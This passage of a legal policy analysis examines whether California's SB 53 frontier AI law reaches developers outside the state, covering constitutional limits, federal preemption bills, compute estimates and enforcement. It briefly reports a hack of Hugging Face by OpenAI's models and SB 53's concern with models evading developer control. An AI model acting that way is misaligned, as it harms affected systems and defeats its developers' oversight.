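The other duties are somewhere in between. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so SB 53 governs conduct at a lab in Texas, though the lab writes most of the rules itself. The incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use may concern events that took place entirely in Texas. California can answer that a dangerous model threatens people in every state and that the law only asks for information. This answer is good under Pike balancing, because the burden is small and the possible benefit is large. It is weaker against the objection that California is directly regulating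 people who have no connection with the state.

That objection can also rest on the Due Process Clause, which bars a state from punishing conduct with which it has no valid connection. Jay's example is an Idaho law that fines people from Virginia for drinking a pint in England. Courts have disagreed about how far this protects companies from demands for information. In 2001 the Eleventh Circuit struck down a Florida law that made insurers report on Holocaust-era policies sold in Germany, because the policies had nothing to do with Florida. The Ninth Circuit upheld a similar California law the following year. Those insurers did business in California, however, which SB 53 as written does not require of developers.

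A court could probably limit SB 53's reach without striking it down. Kedem points out that judges may read a broadly worded law as covering only products sold or used in the state, to avoid a constitutional problem. A lab with no California ties could therefore win its case while the law still applied to OpenAI, Google and any other lab that serves Californians.

### Extra limits for foreign labs

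Courts look more strictly at state laws that burden foreign commerce. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local property tax on Japanese companies' shipping containers, which Japan already taxed in full. The Court was concerned about double taxation and whether the tax would prevent the United States from speaking with "one voice" in its commercial relations with other countries.

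*Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994) made that second test much easier for states to pass. California calculated the tax of multinational groups from their worldwide income, and foreign governments protested strongly. The Court upheld the method, in part because Congress had known about the protests for years and had not banned it. Executive branch policy statements could not invalidate the method because they lacked the force of law.

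The president has more influence over state law when he makes agreements with other countries. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the California insurance law that the Ninth Circuit had upheld. The law obstructed agreements in which the president had backed voluntary settlement of Holocaust-era claims. The Court struck it down even though it was a disclosure law and applied only to insurers doing business in California.

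Neither Perault and Ramaswamy nor Frazier raises these two doctrines against SB 53, so applying them to it is also an inference. A French lab may face a mild version of the double-taxation problem if it has to report on the same model under EU rules, but it can reuse a document, unlike a tax payment. Under *Barclays*, a White House policy against state AI laws would not be enough to displace SB 53 for foreign labs. An international agreement on AI incidents might be enough if it set up a confidential channel between governments and California insisted on separate reports.

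### The executive order and the courts

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he objected that state AI laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. He directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Commerce Department was to publish an evaluation identifying burdensome state laws.

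None of this suspends SB 53. As Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains, an executive order directs the federal government's own work and can't void a state statute. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation Congress authorised can do that. The federal government therefore has to sue and persuade a judge.

Its first such case was against Colorado. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 act, and the Justice Department joined the suit. According to Addicting Info, the department argued that the act would push companies to consider race, sex and religion, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause. That argument doesn't obviously apply to SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risk. Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled on it. Broadband Breakfast's review of the federal campaign on 29 November 2026 mentions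 no federal suit against SB 53 and no official list that names it.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

### Bills in Congress

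Congress could settle the matter, since the limits on California's reach don't apply to a federal statute. It could preempt state AI laws or expressly allow states to regulate commerce in ways that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. So far it has done neither. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would seem to cover SB 53, although Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft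 would not override laws such as Illinois's. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI supported the draft's safety rules and called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but considered it "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law.

The same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the bill's targets, along with the New York and Illinois laws.

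The text is less clear than the summary. "New" could mean duties beyond those in the federal act, or only duties that states create after it passes, though the ban on *enforcing* laws suggests that it covers existing duties too. If so, the act would block SB 53's requirements for transparency reports, published frameworks, internal-use summaries and incident reports. SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas and would probably remain in force. Whether the act would block a developer's duty to follow its own framework is debatable, because that duty concerns conduct rather than disclosure.

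The bill also includes a jurisdictional nexus, which SB 53 lacks. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would cover a Texas lab with customers in Ohio and none in California. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill could thus preempt most of SB 53 while giving California a clearer right to act against developers in other states.

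Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet out. A floor might not preserve all of SB 53. The July bill requires annual audits, which SB 53 does not, but the bill's heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. SB 53 would be stricter on a company with $600 million in revenue that had spent less than that on AI. How much of SB 53 survived would depend largely on whether judges compared the two laws as a whole or duty by duty.

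Any of these bills would have to pass by early January 2027 or be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House. If one becomes law, SB 53 will not apply to the extent that the federal law preempts it, because California wrote that limit into the act.

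## Has SB 53 reached developers outside California in practice?

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. Its clearest effect outside California is in Washington State, where Microsoft rewrote its safety framework partly to account for the law. There is much less sign of an effect abroad. The best-known French and Chinese labs publish little about catastrophic risk, but their models may be too small for the law to cover, so publishing so little isn't necessarily a violation.

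A published framework is weak evidence by itself that SB 53 has influenced a developer, because many companies had one before the law took effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Three are foreign: Naver in South Korea, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Cohere in Canada. A document that cites the law, or a change a company made because of it, would be better evidence.

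### Microsoft and Amazon

The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other labs had made in May 2024. Microsoft updated the framework in February 2026 and, in the change log, attributed the update to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. In the new version, Microsoft promises an initial screening of any model that falls under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's AI Act. It runs benchmark tests of skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering at several points between pre-training and release, and a model that scores high enough gets a deeper assessment.

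California's influence on Microsoft is hard to separate from Europe's. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of risks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control but doesn't include manipulation, while the EU code does include manipulation. Microsoft also now promises to publish major revisions within 30 days, the same deadline as in SB 53.

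Microsoft's framework also covers fine-tuning, an area where SB 53 is unclear. Microsoft screens models that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the base model's compute. This would include a base model trained with 8×10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 3×10^25, a case in which there may be no frontier developer under SB 53. Nothing in the framework indicates that any Microsoft model has passed 10^26 operations, so it shows that the company is preparing for SB 53 but not whether the law already binds it.

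Amazon, also based in Washington State, is better described as a voluntary publisher. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cites the 2024 commitments, not SB 53, as its basis. In it, Amazon promises not to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities unless suitable safeguards are in place, and to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. Amazon uses the same document to define the risks of its Nova models in *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its answers to a voluntary international questionnaire.

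Some of this overlaps with SB 53, which accepts a model card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. But Amazon's central promise concerns public release, while SB 53 also requires large developers' frameworks to cover risks from using models internally. Whether the law requires anything more of Amazon depends on how much compute it used to train its models. By contrast, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, published a framework specifically to comply with it.

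### Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division had no published safety framework. It ranks the French company Mistral last overall and urges it to publish a "full" framework. The index does not cover Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, and neither did METR's list six months earlier.

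A developer that publishes nothing about its safety practices may still disclose them to a regulator. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models give their safety frameworks to the European AI Office but need not publish them in full. The EU's compute threshold for these duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so a model can easily fall under the European rules but not under SB 53.

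Outsiders have two main ways to estimate training compute, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, uses both. One is to multiply the number of chips by the speed each chip achieves in practice and the length of the run. The other is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and by six, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, only those parameters count.

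The table applies these methods to figures that the companies themselves published.

| Model | Published figures | What they imply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3×10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0×10^24 operations, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 |
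| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Over 1 trillion parameters in total, 36 trillion tokens | Above the threshold only if more than about 460 billion parameters are active |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips | At 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, reaching the threshold would take over two and a half years |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were far below the threshold. Mistral Large 3 almost certainly was too, since even chips running twice as fast would have needed about 16 months to reach it. The estimate for Qwen3-Max is less certain. Its training would have taken about 2.2×10^26 operations if the model used all of its parameters for every token, but about 1.1×10^25 if it used 5% of them. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both use about 5% or less, so the lower figure is much more plausible.

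These calculations leave out later training, such as reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts. All four models are also at least a year old, so the figures don't show whether the companies' newest models are covered. They do suggest that these labs were silent when SB 53 took effect most likely because the law didn't require them to make disclosures.

### Why outsiders can seldom check

A developer knows how many chips it used to train a model and for how long, but outsiders have to estimate the training compute from what the developer publishes. One missing number can make that estimate useless, as with Qwen3-Max. Downloadable weights show a model's size but not how much data it processed in training. A developer could also keep training a model for months after its first release without announcing how much compute that took.

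SB 53 does little to show which developers it covers. Its transparency report does not have to state the model's training compute, and a company below the threshold doesn't have to say so. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a lab has no duties under the law or is ignoring them.

The public also can't learn much from the reports that developers send to the state, because incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymised and combined information. A Paris lab could therefore send California everything the law requires without any outsider knowing.

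The Department of Technology must weigh this problem in its recommendations, due by 1 January 2027. SB 53 also requires the department to consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will apply to it. These aims can conflict. A test based on a finished model's capabilities would be easier for outsiders to check than one based on training compute, because they could run the model themselves, but the developer wouldn't know the result before training.

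A private company's revenue is also hard to check. Alibaba's published accounts show revenue far above the $500 million threshold, but DeepSeek and Moonshot are privately held, and an outsider would have to know which affiliates to count.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November 2026, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They describe SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and government bodies check the companies' claims. For a foreign lab, California would first have to check whether SB 53 covers the company. Singer and colleagues also expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm "within their borders", which is a narrower territorial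 basis than SB 53's.

### From a violation to a paid penalty

If a large frontier developer outside California deploys a model without publishing the required report, California's Attorney General would have to find out, sue, persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over the company, win, and collect the penalty. If the Attorney General decides a case against a foreign lab isn't worth bringing, no rival or customer can bring it instead.

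SB 53 may apply to a company even if a California court lacks power over that company, which is called personal jurisdiction. A company can ordinarily face any lawsuit in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. In other states, the lawsuit must arise from or relate to the company's own contacts with the state. Microsoft and Amazon are incorporated and headquartered outside California, but they sell AI services to Californians on a large scale, so a claim about a model they offer there would probably meet this test. A claim about a model that Microsoft used only in Redmond would be harder to connect to California.

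California's most helpful recent precedent for reaching a foreign lab that sells chatbot access is *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought clothes on his phone from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He alleged that Shopify put tracking software on the phone and used his data without consent. Shopify argued that it served shops everywhere and did not single out California. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed in California. It held that a company can direct its conduct at California without treating Californians differently from others, and noted Briskin's allegation that Shopify knew where his phone was.

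A French lab that sells subscriptions to Californians therefore could not avoid jurisdiction just because it offers the same service worldwide. But Briskin sued over something done to his own phone, while a missing transparency report injures no particular customer. The Attorney General would also probably sue in state court, where *Briskin* is persuasive but not binding. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Snowney v. Harrah's* (2005) offers some support for jurisdiction there, since it let a Californian sue Nevada hotels that advertised in California and took bookings from its residents online.

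Winning in court would not guarantee that California gets paid. The state can seize assets inside its borders, and it might be able to intercept money that a Californian app store owes a foreign lab. If the lab has no assets in the United States, California would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. That court could refuse under an old rule, which Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825: "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

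That rule mainly concerns payments that punish a wrong against the public, and SB 53's civil penalties closely resemble such payments. Foreign courts are more willing to enforce awards to private parties. In 2017, for example, a court in Wuhan recognised a Los Angeles judgment in a private dispute over a sale of shares. A penalty owed to the State of California would be much harder to collect in China, and because penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, trying to collect one might cost more than it brought in.

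American states generally have to enforce each other's money judgments, although the Supreme Court has not extended that duty to penal judgments. The exception matters little for Microsoft or Amazon, which have plenty of property in California from which the state could collect.

The table assumes that each company is a large frontier developer and that SB 53 applies to it as written.

| Developer | Would a California court have jurisdiction? | Could California collect? |
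|---|---|---|
| Washington State company selling in California | Probably, for models it offers there | Yes, from its property in the state |
| Foreign lab selling access to Californians | Probably, though the link to a missing report is open to argument | Only if it has money or property within reach of US courts |
| Foreign lab that only posts weights | Doubtful | Probably not, if it has no US assets |

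### Weights that anyone can download

Posting model weights for anyone to use counts as deployment under SB 53, so a foreign frontier developer that does this would have to publish a transparency report even if it never sold anything. Whether the developer could be brought before a California court is a separate question.

*Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002) is an unfavorable precedent for the state. Matthew Pavlovich, who lived in Texas, had led a project that posted code for decrypting DVDs on its website. The licensing body for the encryption sued him in California, arguing that he knew the code would harm the film industry there. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that this knowledge was not enough to give the state's courts jurisdiction over him. A lab that puts weights on a public website looks more like Pavlovich than like Shopify, which dealt directly with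 a phone in California. The state would have a stronger case if the lab actively supported Californian customers or sold licences.

California can more easily reach the companies that host the weights or build products on them, but SB 53 imposes no duties on them unless they are frontier developers themselves. A San Francisco startup could offer a Chinese frontier model to millions of Californians without publishing anything about the model's catastrophic risks. If the Chinese lab published nothing either, the state would have a legal claim only against the lab, and it could hardly enforce that claim.

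In September 2026, Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that "the genie is out of the bottle" because countless models are free to download, many of them from overseas.

### Enforcement and departures since January

The Attorney General does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 from anyone yet. The most detailed public accusation is against OpenAI, a California company. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said the company had released the model without the special safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's framework calls for when a model has high cybersecurity risk.

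Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, though it may rest on laws other than SB 53. SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, which limits the law even for California labs. A state emergency official testified in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", and LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that the hack did not fit three of the law's four incident categories and that the fourth was doubtful.

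At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She probably knows no more about compliance by labs in Paris or Hangzhou than by companies near San Francisco. In Mission Local's reporting, the emergency office discussed which incidents count but not where a developer must be located.

The Future of Life Institute found that five of the largest developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Critics had predicted that companies would leave California or withhold models from its residents. Some companies may still have reacted less visibly, since a company can delay a model or hire in Texas without giving a reason.

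Even a model's withdrawal would be poor evidence of SB 53's effect unless its developer explained the decision. In June 2026, for instance, Californians lost access to Anthropic's frontier model Fable 5 only days after its release because the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.
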